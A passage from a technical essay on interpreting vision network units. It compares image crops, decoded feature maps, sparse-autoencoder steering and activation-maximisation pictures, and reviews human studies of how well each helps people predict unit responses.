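This formula expresses the re-encoding check, where φ(x) denotes the activations of the original image and φ(x̃) those of the generated image.

One of their examples is a medical image showing a heart on the right side of the patient's body. Their method, guided by the vision model Qwen-2B, found several images that have nearly the same features but show the heart on the left. Any one of these would pass a re-encoding check. A viewer who saw only that one would conclude that the model encodes a heart on the left, even though its features barely distinguish the two sides.

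When several images share the same features, the image prior also affects which one the decoder produces. Rousselot and colleagues showed this with coloured digits, where they knew exactly which colour combinations gave the same features. A diffusion model trained on digits with unrelated foreground and background colours still produced images that matched the features well, but the colours followed the wrong distribution.

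If an image only has to match the 2,048 selected graph node responses, the fiber has at least 150,528 − 2,048 = 148,480 dimensions. Most of the images in it are not natural, but it is large enough to contain birds with many different colours, backgrounds and feather patterns.

A direct way to test a detail is to change it and encode the picture again. For example, if a decoded ear is black and repainting it brown doesn't change the selected responses, those responses don't encode the colour.

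Rousselot and colleagues also offer a sensible standard for how close a match has to be, comparing the generated image's fiber loss with that of the nearest neighbour in a dataset. If the generated image matches no better than an existing photograph, a researcher might as well show the photograph.

### Separating the nodes from the prior

The simplest control is to decode an empty map, with every response set to zero. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders for convolutional layers treat all positions alike, so such a decoder should produce a flat tone or a small repeating texture, except near the borders. If the backgrounds in the filtered pictures match this output, they are the decoder's default output.

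A more demanding control is to decode the same number of randomly chosen nodes from the same photograph, after scaling the map to the same norm. If the bird looks just as clear, choosing the nodes with the highest inference scores contributed little to its clarity. But the random nodes still carry information about the photograph, so a second control is to decode nodes from a different photograph of the same kind of bird. If the resulting picture has an error of 0.8 against the first photograph, and the picture from the correct nodes has an error of 0.6, the correct nodes have reduced the error by a quarter. The rest of the resemblance is common to birds in general. Zhang, Liang and Zhou propose a similar comparison for brain decoding, including a null within the same category, but have not yet validated it.

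Researchers can also vary the prior. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) describes inverting features, including ones predicted from brain recordings, by adjusting pixels directly, through an untrained generator whose architecture favours natural images, and with a diffusion model. Anything that appears only with the diffusion model may come from that model rather than from the features. Onoo and colleagues removed the network and added noise directly to the pixels. Recovery then tolerated much less noise than in VGG19's middle layers, so their image prior alone could not explain the earlier results.

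Finally, Zhang and colleagues could retrain the decoder on filtered maps. Dosovitskiy and Brox's SIFT decoder suggests that this would work. SIFT describes an image only at selected points, so the decoder's input was zero everywhere else. Because the decoder had been trained on such inputs, it produced natural, slightly blurry pictures. However, its input contained much more information than the filtered maps would. One example had about 3,000 points, each with more than a hundred values.

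Retraining the decoder on filtered maps would remove the mismatch but not the decoder's prior. A decoder trained on thousands of filtered maps of birds may become very good at completing birds from a few responses. For a fair comparison, the control with random nodes would therefore need its own decoder, trained on randomly filtered maps.

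## Whether either picture isolates one node

Neither kind of picture isolates what a single node contributes. A group of crops shows one node in many photographs, but each crop also includes everything else in its 70-pixel square. Each decoded image that Zhang and colleagues made shows many nodes in a single photograph, so one node's contribution is mixed with those of all the others.

### Properties that occur together

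Even a tight crop shows several properties at once, such as colour, texture and pattern. If these always appear together, a ranking of photographs can't show which of them activates the node.

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from sparse autoencoder features, not graph nodes. Two features activate on nearly identical photographs and on the same feathers, but one encodes whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. Nine crops for each would look much the same, so a viewer would probably give both the same label.

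An explanatory graph can't separate two properties that share a position, which must happen constantly. The second graph layer for VGG-16 has 20,480 nodes, but its feature maps have only 784 positions, so each position in a photograph has an average of 26 nodes. Nodes at the same position have exactly the same crop in that photograph. Each node ranks the photographs separately, so their top crops can still differ, but only if the properties vary independently across the collection. If all the densely spotted wings are also dark, a node for spots and a node for darkness could have the same top nine crops.

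### Decoding one neuron by itself

The obvious way to isolate a node with a decoder is to keep its response and set all the others to zero. Dosovitskiy and Brox tried this with single neurons in AlexNet's fully connected layers. The most interpretable pictures came from the last layer, FC8, where each neuron stands for one class, such as "apple". These pictures looked more like the average of all the images in a class than a typical example of it. Some were more or less recognisable and others weren't.

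Training on squared error encourages this kind of average, as it does for whole layers. This is only a loose explanation, though, because no real photograph would activate one FC8 neuron and leave the other 999 at exactly zero.

A graph node would probably do worse. In the 10th layer of VGG-16, the graph matches each node to one of 401,408 units. With a decoder like the one for AlexNet's convolutional layers, that unit could change only the nearby part of the picture. The rest would look the same as when the map is empty.

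A more basic problem is that responses can matter in combination. Suppose a decoder draws a dark spot with strength max(0, a + b − 3), where a and b are the responses of two nodes. If both are 2, the spot has strength 1. Decoding either node alone produces no spot, yet removing either one from the complete map erases the spot. A picture of one node alone can therefore miss what that node does in a real photograph.

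*Feature visualization* can avoid such unnatural inputs. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) uses a generator trained to invert a network's activations, and searches for a generator input that produces an image the chosen neuron responds to strongly. The search doesn't constrain the other neurons. As with crops, the picture therefore shows something that activates the neuron, but not which of the picture's properties are responsible. The paper also found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognisable its picture was, so a clear picture isn't a sign of a strong response.

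### Changing one feature and leaving the rest

The alternative is to change one activation, leave the others in place, and compare the decoded pictures. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues more generally that understanding a vision model takes controlled experiments as well as observation.

Neukirch and colleagues did such an experiment on ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, using their diffusion-based decoder FeatInv. They split the network's last feature map φ into components, each meant to represent one concept, and reduced one component φ_c to a quarter of its size:

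φ′ = φ − 0.75 · φ_c

They decoded φ and φ′ from the same random seed so that the generator's noise would not cause differences between the pictures. Then they measured how much each pixel's colour had changed and took the median over several seeds. In photographs of an indigo bunting, a songbird, changing one concept mostly affected the sky and background, another the bird's head and breast, and a third the branches and leaves. Reducing a concept worked better than increasing it. These concepts are much broader than graph nodes, since three of them covered most of the picture.

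Gu and colleagues apply the same idea to individual sparse autoencoder features, with a method called RecSAEI. They start with a vision transformer, either DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, which represents each of a photograph's 256 patches with 1,024 activations. A sparse autoencoder trained on the second-to-last layer encodes these activations using 16,384 features, about 32 of which are active in a typical patch.

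To study one feature, they multiply its activation z by a factor γ. The simplest next step would be to rebuild the patch from the altered list of features. But a sparse autoencoder never rebuilds activations perfectly, so its errors would appear in the picture along with the intended change. Gu and colleagues therefore keep the original activations h and add only the change:

h′ = h + (γ − 1) z w

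Here w is the feature's direction. If z is 5, setting γ to 0 subtracts 5w, which removes the feature. Setting γ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 2 adds 5w, which doubles the feature.

They edit only the patches where the feature is most active, taking the fewest that hold at least 80 percent of its total activation, but never fewer than four. The edited patches pass through the encoder's last layer, and the decoder of a representation autoencoder turns the result into an image. The viewer then compares an image with the feature weakened to one with it strengthened.

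The method's main advantage is that it compares two pictures. Anything the decoder's image prior adds regardless of the feature appears in both, so the viewer can ignore it. Photographs with high and low activations of one feature suggested that it encoded pale tail feathers, but it could also have encoded the tail's pose, its prominence or whether the bird was flying. Increasing the feature brightened the tail towards white, so colour is the best explanation.

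The image prior can still affect the difference between the pictures. If white-tailed birds in the decoder's training photographs usually have a certain wing shape, the decoder may change the wing as well as the tail.

Gu and colleagues also fed the decoded pictures back into the encoder to check whether the feature had changed as intended. It moved in the right direction in only 64.4 percent of cases, compared with the roughly half expected from pictures unrelated to the feature. This is a serious weakness, because the pictures were supposed to show the intended change.

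The figure was 87.0 percent for features that describe the whole image, which the researchers changed indirectly by steering many patch features together. Changing a single patch feature seems to be the harder case, and the effect isn't always local. When they changed only one feature, which was more active in the background than on the bird, nearly the entire image changed.

### Testing whether the decoded changes help

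Gu and colleagues tested whether these pictures explain a feature by having a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, use them to predict which of two images activates the feature more. They built eight benchmarks, one for each combination of four photograph collections and two encoders. Each benchmark has 1,000 features, with five pairs of images per feature.

The pairs are fairly difficult. The two images must be more similar overall, according to the encoder, than 99 percent of random pairs, but one must activate the feature strongly and the other no more than 15 percent as much. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

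The results for DINOv3, in percent, were as follows. NABirds and CUB are collections of bird photographs.

| Evidence shown to the judge | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description of top examples | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top examples | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top examples and decoded changes | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top and low-activation examples | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
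| All three | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

On NABirds, adding decoded changes to the top examples gains 1.9 points, while adding low-activation examples gains 6.7. Decoded changes still add 1.8 points when the judge already has both kinds of example, so they seem to contain information that the real photographs lack. Gu and colleagues also conclude that activation shows where a feature occurs, while intervention helps identify which property the feature controls.

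The gains are small, however. With 5,000 pairs, an accuracy of about 70 percent has a standard error of roughly 0.65 points, and probably more because the pairs come in groups of five that share a feature, so a gain of one or two points in a single benchmark is not very convincing. Adding decoded changes to both kinds of example improved accuracy in seven of the eight benchmarks, which makes the gains more convincing.

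Changing how the active region was marked for the judge had a larger effect. In a smaller test with 200 features from NABirds, top examples gave 67.0 percent accuracy when a contour marked the region and 70.6 percent when a coloured overlay did. Anyone comparing crops with decoded pictures would need to take similar care in how they present both.

The exception was ImageNet with DINOv3, where adding decoded changes to the top examples lowered accuracy from 74.7 to 71.4 percent. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's categories are broader, which makes the more active image easier to identify. This could explain why decoded changes help less there, but not why they lowered accuracy. The directions from DINOv3's autoencoder may have been worse, since its reconstruction error was highest on ImageNet. But SigLIP 2's autoencoder also had its highest error on ImageNet, and decoded changes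 still raised accuracy slightly there, from 71.8 to 72.3 percent.

The test had no condition with decoded changes alone, so it can't show whether they explain a feature better or worse than top examples. It also had no condition with decoded changes along a random direction, which would show how much of the gain depends on changing the right feature. The judge was a model, which may use the pictures differently than a person would.

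### Low-activation examples as a contrast

Low-activation examples improved on top examples by 1.7 to 6.9 points in all eight benchmarks. They also require much less computation than decoded changes because they need no second network. Gu and colleagues compare them to an indirect intervention, since the viewer sees photographs with and without the feature.

However, the photographs differ in many other ways. If white tails are visible only on flying birds, the low-activation examples will show neither white tails nor flight, and the viewer still can't tell which one activates the node.

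*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) discusses a test in which participants see images that activate a neuron strongly and images that barely activate it, and have to match a new image to the strong group. A participant can get the right answer by grouping similar images, without understanding the neuron. In one trial, the weak images make it obvious that the neuron doesn't detect corn, so a participant can rule out the image of corn, but it is hard to tell from the strong images what the neuron does detect.

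This shortcut should be less useful in the test by Gu and colleagues, because both images in a pair are very similar overall. It could still explain part of the gain from low-activation examples, especially when the lowest-ranked photographs show something completely different.

The lowest-scoring crops for a graph node would often be uninformative, because the part is hidden or the node has matched a unit in the wrong place. A better contrast would be a photograph in which the linked nodes clearly show where the part should be, but the filter responds weakly there. For a supposed ear node, this might be an ear at an unusual angle or with different fur. Comparing the top crops with such a crop would reveal much more about the node than comparing them with a patch of grass.

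### Describing a steered feature in words

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* isolates a feature differently, and uses a language model's description of the effect instead of a decoder's picture. The researchers gave a blank white image to Gemma 3 and InternVL3, two models that accept both images and text. They added one sparse autoencoder feature's direction at every position in a layer of the model's image encoder and asked the model to describe the image. Because the image is blank, no feathers, branches or sky accompany the feature.

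They compared these descriptions with ones based on the five images that activate the feature most. To score a description, they had an image generator produce pictures from it and fed these to the encoder. The score is the probability that such a picture activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. These are the scores for features from a middle layer, with heat maps marking the active regions of the top images:

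| Basis for the description | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on a blank image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top five images | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Top five images with steering | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering on a blank image did clearly worse than using the top images, but steering on the top images did best. Steering and top images did about equally well on another measure, which checks whether the region matching the description overlaps the region where the feature is active.

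A language model also has a prior. The largest Gemma 3 model described a stylised bird in flight when the researchers gave it the blank image without steering. A control experiment suggests that the descriptions still depend on the feature. On a sample of 1,000 features, steering with the real directions scored 0.691, compared with 0.439 for random directions of the same length.

Steering also revealed a common mistake in descriptions based on top images. Among the 300 features for which the two methods disagreed most about the region, steering often described the background accurately, while the top images led the model to describe an animal. For example, the model described a bird on a branch when the feature encoded the branches. InternVL3 made this mistake for 41.7 percent of these features when a heat map marked the active region in the whole photograph, but for only 6.3 percent when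 the inactive patches were hidden.

This supports using crops to interpret graph nodes, since those crops also hide most of the photograph. An intervention could help most when properties occur in the same part of the image, as the presence and density of a feather pattern do.

### A proposal for graph nodes

Zhang and colleagues do not report changing one node and decoding the result, so the experiment below is a proposal and may not work.

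The researcher would need a decoder for the chosen layer, trained on complete feature maps. All the other responses would stay in place, so the decoder's input would be much closer to its training data than a filtered map is.

It is less obvious what to change. A node has no direction like w, only a filter and a matched unit. Changing that one unit would probably be too little, because a part usually produces a peak several units wide. One solution is to use the node's share of the credit for each unit, which the graph's mixture model already provides. Call this share rₓ. The new response could then be

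fₓ′ = fₓ + (γ − 1) rₓ fₓ

which has the same form as the RecSAEI formula. Suppose a unit at the ear has a response of 8 and the ear node has 75 percent of the credit. Setting γ to 0 lowers the response to 2. A unit at the neck with the same response, for which the ear node has 9 percent of the credit, drops only to about 7.3. With γ at 2, the two responses rise to 14 and about 8.7.

The researcher would decode the reduced and increased maps for the same photograph and compare the resulting images. They would then repeat this for other photographs, including some in which the node's score is only moderate. If the ear changes colour every time but keeps its shape, the node probably encodes something about colour.

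A lack of visible change would be harder to interpret. The 10th layer of VGG-16 has 511 other filters, and several may respond to the same ear, so the decoder could still draw it without this node. Changing all the nodes at that position together would show whether the decoder's output responds to changes there at all. The experiment still could not separate two nodes of the same filter that have settled on the same spot, because it would change almost the same responses for both.

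Each comparison would also need a control, such as an equally large change to another filter's node at the same position. If both changes brighten the ear, the effect isn't specific to the original node.

Finally, the researcher should re-encode the decoded pictures and check that the node's score falls in the reduced version and rises in the increased one. This is necessary because a change inside the encoder may not carry over to the decoded picture. When Gu and colleagues pushed a whole-image feature directly along its gradient, its activation rose by 342.5 inside the encoder. After they decoded the picture and encoded it again, the activation was 18.5 lower than without the push.

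## Whether people can predict a node's behaviour from the pictures

A picture can reflect a node accurately and still mislead viewers, who might mistake a detector of small dark discs for an eye detector. Purity ratings can't reveal this mistake. A more direct test is to show people pictures for a unit and ask them to predict how it will respond to new images.

Researchers have run several tests like this since 2020, all on whole filters or sparse autoencoder features rather than graph nodes. Most compare photographs with synthetic pictures made by activation maximisation, not by a trained decoder.

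### Activation maximisation

Activation maximisation searches for an image that makes one unit respond as strongly as possible. Nguyen and colleagues write the problem as

x* = argmaxₓ (a(x) − R(x))

where a(x) is the unit's response to the image x, and R(x) is a penalty for images that don't look natural. The search usually starts from random noise and repeats the step

x ← x + ε₁ · ∂a/∂x − ε₂ · ∂R/∂x

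The first gradient changes the pixels to raise the response fastest. The second makes the image look more natural, for example by smoothing it. The constants ε₁ and ε₂ set the size of each change.

A decoder is trained to match a photograph and uses the activations of other units. Activation maximisation does neither, so its pictures tend to exaggerate whatever activates the chosen unit. People may therefore find one kind of picture easy to use and the other hard.

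An image optimised for one unit may not be specific to that unit. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimised for the class "hartebeest" may activate the "impala" unit even more, since the two antelopes look alike.

Synthetic pictures can lead to correct predictions. Nguyen and colleagues describe images optimised to make a captioning network write that a bird is sitting on a branch. The images showed branches and trees but no birds, which suggested that the network would report a bird whenever a branch was present. When the researchers edited the bird out of a real photograph, the network still reported one. We can't tell from this one example how often people draw the right conclusion from such pictures.

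### Natural and synthetic images compared

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on a CNN's intermediate layers. They used InceptionV1 and defined a filter's activation as its average response over its feature map. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activate a filter strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activates it more. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

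Ten participants chose correctly in 92 ± 2 percent of trials when the example images were photographs and in 82 ± 4 percent when they were synthetic (margins are two standard errors). Without examples, their accuracy was close to chance. Photographs also made them more confident and sped up their correct answers by about 3.7 seconds.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, gave similar results. Experts did no better than people with no experience of CNNs. With nine strong and nine weak examples, accuracy was 91 percent for photographs and 72 percent for synthetic images. With one strong example and no weak ones, it was 73 percent for photographs and about 65 percent for synthetic images. Showing more images helped, especially when the images were photographs, so a fair comparison of crops and decoded pictures would need to show equal numbers of each.

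Photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. This is reasonable, but a participant can also match photographs by their general look without working out what the filter detects. The researchers were often surprised that participants found the right answer.

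The task was also designed to be as easy as possible. The two test photographs came from opposite ends of the filter's range, so 92 percent is closer to an upper limit than to a typical level of understanding.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Supporters of synthetic images had argued that such images isolate what causes a response, while photographs also show things that merely occur alongside it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) by asking people to predict how a change would affect the response.

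They took a photograph that strongly activates a filter and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants saw nine strongly activating examples and chose the copy they thought would activate the filter more. A separate group of 50 online participants saw each type of example.

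Accuracy was 67 percent with synthetic images and between 66 and 67 percent with photographs, a mixture of both, or partly blurred photographs. Participants who saw no examples reached 60 percent, so the examples closed only about a sixth of the gap between that and a perfect score. Two simple rules that use no examples each reached 63 percent: choosing the copy that hides less of the main object, and choosing the copy whose square covers the less varied region.

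Of the images in these experiments, the blurred photographs are the most like crops of a graph node, because they left only the most important patch sharp. They worked no better than complete photographs. Blurring the surroundings shows a viewer where to look, but evidently does little to explain what matters there, at least for these filters.

Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores, because two of the researchers did the task themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. But a fixed square may cover only part of the relevant feature, or several features at once. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation, so some trials may have been hard because the right answer depended on a small difference.

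### Moderate activations

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, applied the 2020 test to 767 units in nine networks, collecting more than 130,000 responses. Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did in every network tested with both. With photographs, accuracy was around 80 percent, and it was no higher for newer or larger networks than for InceptionV1.

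For two of the networks, they then made the test images slightly less extreme but left the examples unchanged. They took the strongly activating test image from the 99th percentile of the filter's activations instead of the very top. Such an image still activates the filter more than 99 percent of images do, but accuracy dropped sharply when the examples were photographs and came close to chance when they were synthetic images. Accuracy fell further at the 95th percentile, where they tested only photographs as examples.

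This is the best human evidence that top-ranked patches may explain little about a filter's responses below the top of the ranking. The participants had learned something about the filter, but not enough to predict weaker responses that were still unusually strong.

Perhaps the images that activated the filter moderately did so for a different reason, as the bonnets did in the earlier example of an ear node. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against this on the grounds that the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly. Their argument isn't conclusive, since two overlapping groups of images can also produce a smooth distribution. In either case, someone who saw only the strongest examples would make poor predictions.

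Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing the roughly 7,000 units of InceptionV1 this way would cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing all 61,440 nodes of a VGG-16 explanatory graph would cost about $220,000, so any realistic test would have to use a sample.

### Ruling out the wrong answer

In the two-image test, people can also use the weakly activating examples to rule out the wrong answer, as in the earlier trial with the image of corn. To measure how much this helps, Colin and colleagues, in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the test for two networks from the 2023 study. They replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's ranking, which should reveal almost nothing about the unit.

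Participants should then have scored about 50 percent. They scored 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6 percent for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials), both significantly above chance.

The original study reported 83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines leaves about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses the ranking. But the two networks roughly tie if we divide each gain by the points available above the baseline. ResNet-50 gained 23 of 40 points and ViT-B/32 gained 26.4 of 46.4, both about 57 percent. The control experiment is therefore a good reason to distrust small differences between networks, but a weaker reason to think that ViT-B/32 is easier to interpret.

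The same problem could affect the comparison of photographs with synthetic images, because weakly activating photographs may be easier to use for elimination than weakly activating synthetic images. In Borowski and colleagues' experiment, photographs led by 19 points when participants saw nine strong and nine weak examples. They still led by about 8 points when participants saw one strong example and no weak ones, so the advantage of photographs is probably real, though elimination may have inflated it. The 2021 test also used only strong examples, and it measured accuracy without any examples, so its 60 percent baseline already accounts for general guesswork.

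### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-image choice with tasks in which participants cannot find the answer by ruling out a wrong option. They used sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

In one task, the participant clicks on the place in a new photograph where the feature should be most active. The correct region comes from a heat map, made by hiding random parts of the photograph and recording how the feature's activation changes. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower heat-map value than the clicked one, and p_μ the share with a value below the map's average. The score is

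s = 0.5 · p / p_μ, if p is below p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

For example, if 70 percent of the pixels are below average and the participant clicks a pixel with a higher value than 94 percent of all pixels, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.3, or 0.9.

Random clicks score 0.75 − 0.5p_μ on average, which is 0.4 in this example, whereas Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance. A feature confined to a small area tends to have a high p_μ, so random clicks score lower for it than for a widespread feature. Scores are therefore not perfectly comparable between features.

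In the other task, the participant describes the feature in a short sentence and rates their confidence from 1 to 5. Plausibility is the description's similarity, measured with CLIP, to crops from the nine photographs that activate the feature most. Agreement is the similarity between different participants' descriptions of the same feature, measured with a language model that compares sentences.

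| Network | Click score (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The supervised networks learned from labelled images, while the other four are general-purpose models. All four scored below ViT-B, the supervised network of similar size, on clicks, plausibility and agreement. CLIP gives only about 0.19 to a description paired with images of an unrelated feature, so the plausibility scores are not as poor as they look.

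Networks whose features' activations concentrated more tightly in small regions tended to have higher click scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Performance on standard vision tasks did not predict these scores. The correlation is mildly encouraging for graph nodes, since each node matches a single unit, but six networks are very few for a correlation.

Confidence was a poor guide to the other scores. Its rank correlation was only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but those features had the lowest click score and the lowest agreement. A reader who feels that a printed group of crops or a decoded bird makes sense therefore has only weak evidence of having understood it.

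A description can also be plausible but inaccurate. "A bird's eye" fits nine crops of birds' eyes, even if the feature responds to any dark disc. The click task could expose this mistake only if the new photograph contained a dark disc somewhere other than the bird's eye.

Every participant saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and their heat maps, so the study can't show which kind of picture helped, or whether the synthetic image helped at all.

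### Which objections to synthetic pictures apply to decoders

Synthetic images have become easier to recognise since the 2020 experiment. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers are distributed similarly to those from real reference images, rather than maximising a unit's activation. In a study, 58 participants rated these images as better matches to class names and to strongly activating crops than earlier synthetic images. The participants' free descriptions of the new images were also closer to the correct class names.

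These tasks measure whether a picture is recognisable, not whether it helps someone predict new activations. For units in intermediate layers, the reference images are the patches that activate the unit most, so the picture may also miss the same things as a set of crops.

A more basic problem is that a network can process synthetic images differently from natural ones. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this by adding a small circuit to InceptionV1. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. A classifier E outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for images produced by activation maximisation. The circuit then computes

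B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

where k is larger than any response of D or F. For a natural image, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. During activation maximisation, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. The new unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its synthetic picture shows a doughnut. When Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

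This trick would not directly affect a decoder, because a decoder learns from the activations of photographs, and the circuit behaves normally on photographs. But the trick could distort the check in which a researcher feeds the decoded picture back into the CNN. If E responded to that picture as it does to one made by activation maximisation, A would respond to doughnuts, and a faithful picture of a feather might seem to fail the check.

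Synthetic images can be unrepresentative even when nobody has tampered with the network. Geirhos and colleagues also compared the activations that synthetic images and photographs of the same class produced in an ordinary InceptionV1. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is typical of two photographs from the same class and 0 is typical of two from different classes. The similarity was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

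This test would also work for decoded pictures, which could be compared with the original photographs. The decoded pictures might not activate the node as the originals do, since Dosovitskiy and Brox found quite different activations when the decoder was trained on pixel error alone. Crops don't have this problem as long as the CNN processes the complete photographs they come from.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that a unit's extremes say very little about the rest of its behaviour. Suppose a viewer knows the images that activate a unit most and least, along with both activations, which are 8 and 0. By always guessing 4, the viewer is never off by more than 4. The theorem says that no other rule can guarantee anything better. Whatever rule the viewer uses, some possible network unit has exactly the same extremes but makes the rule wrong by at least 4 on some image. (The paper calls this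 rule a "decoder", but it means a way of making predictions and has nothing to do with image decoders.)

Geirhos and colleagues point out that the argument extends to the photographs that activate a unit most, so it also applies to crops. It doesn't apply directly to decoded pictures, because these don't show a unit's extremes, but a handful of decoded pictures still can't determine how a node responds to every other image. Both limitations concern the worst case, and real units are not arbitrary functions. Participants in the 2020 experiment did much better than chance even with synthetic images.

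### The missing test of decoded pictures

There appears to be no published experiment in which people predict a unit's responses from decoded pictures, although neighbouring fields such as brain decoding may have tried something similar. The closest test is by Gu and colleagues, who had a language model make the predictions. Dosovitskiy and Brox drew conclusions from decoded images about what a whole layer preserves, which doesn't require predicting a single unit's behaviour.

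An experiment on graph nodes could divide participants into five groups. The first would see nine image crops that strongly activate a node. The second would see nine pairs of decoded pictures, one of each pair with the node's response reduced and the other with it increased. The third would see both the crops and the pairs, and the fourth would see no pictures. The fifth would see crops and pairs for a different node in the same layer, to measure how well people can predict the node's behaviour from irrelevant pictures.

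Each participant would then choose which of two new photographs gives the node a higher inference score. Both photographs should show the part clearly, so that nobody can succeed just by noticing, for example, that an ear is missing. The scores should come from the whole range, not only the extremes, and participants should not see low-scoring examples that would help them answer by elimination.

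The click task would be less useful here, because a participant who knows that the node marks ears could find the ear without knowing anything else about the node. The task wouldn't need a heat map, though, since the node's inferred position already gives the correct answer.

A harder version could follow the 2021 experiment and use two edited copies of the same photograph, one with the ear's colour changed and the other with its shape changed. The participant would predict which edit lowers the node's score more. If decoded pictures have an advantage over crops, it should be clearest in this task, because every crop shows colour and shape together.

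The experiment would not need to be very large. If the true accuracies were around 70 percent, about 1,300 independent trials per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups at the usual 5 percent significance level. Repeated answers about the same node are not independent, so the real number would be somewhat higher. In a pilot, Colin and colleagues got a more stable average by testing more units than by collecting more answers per unit, so it would be better to use several hundred nodes with a few answers each.
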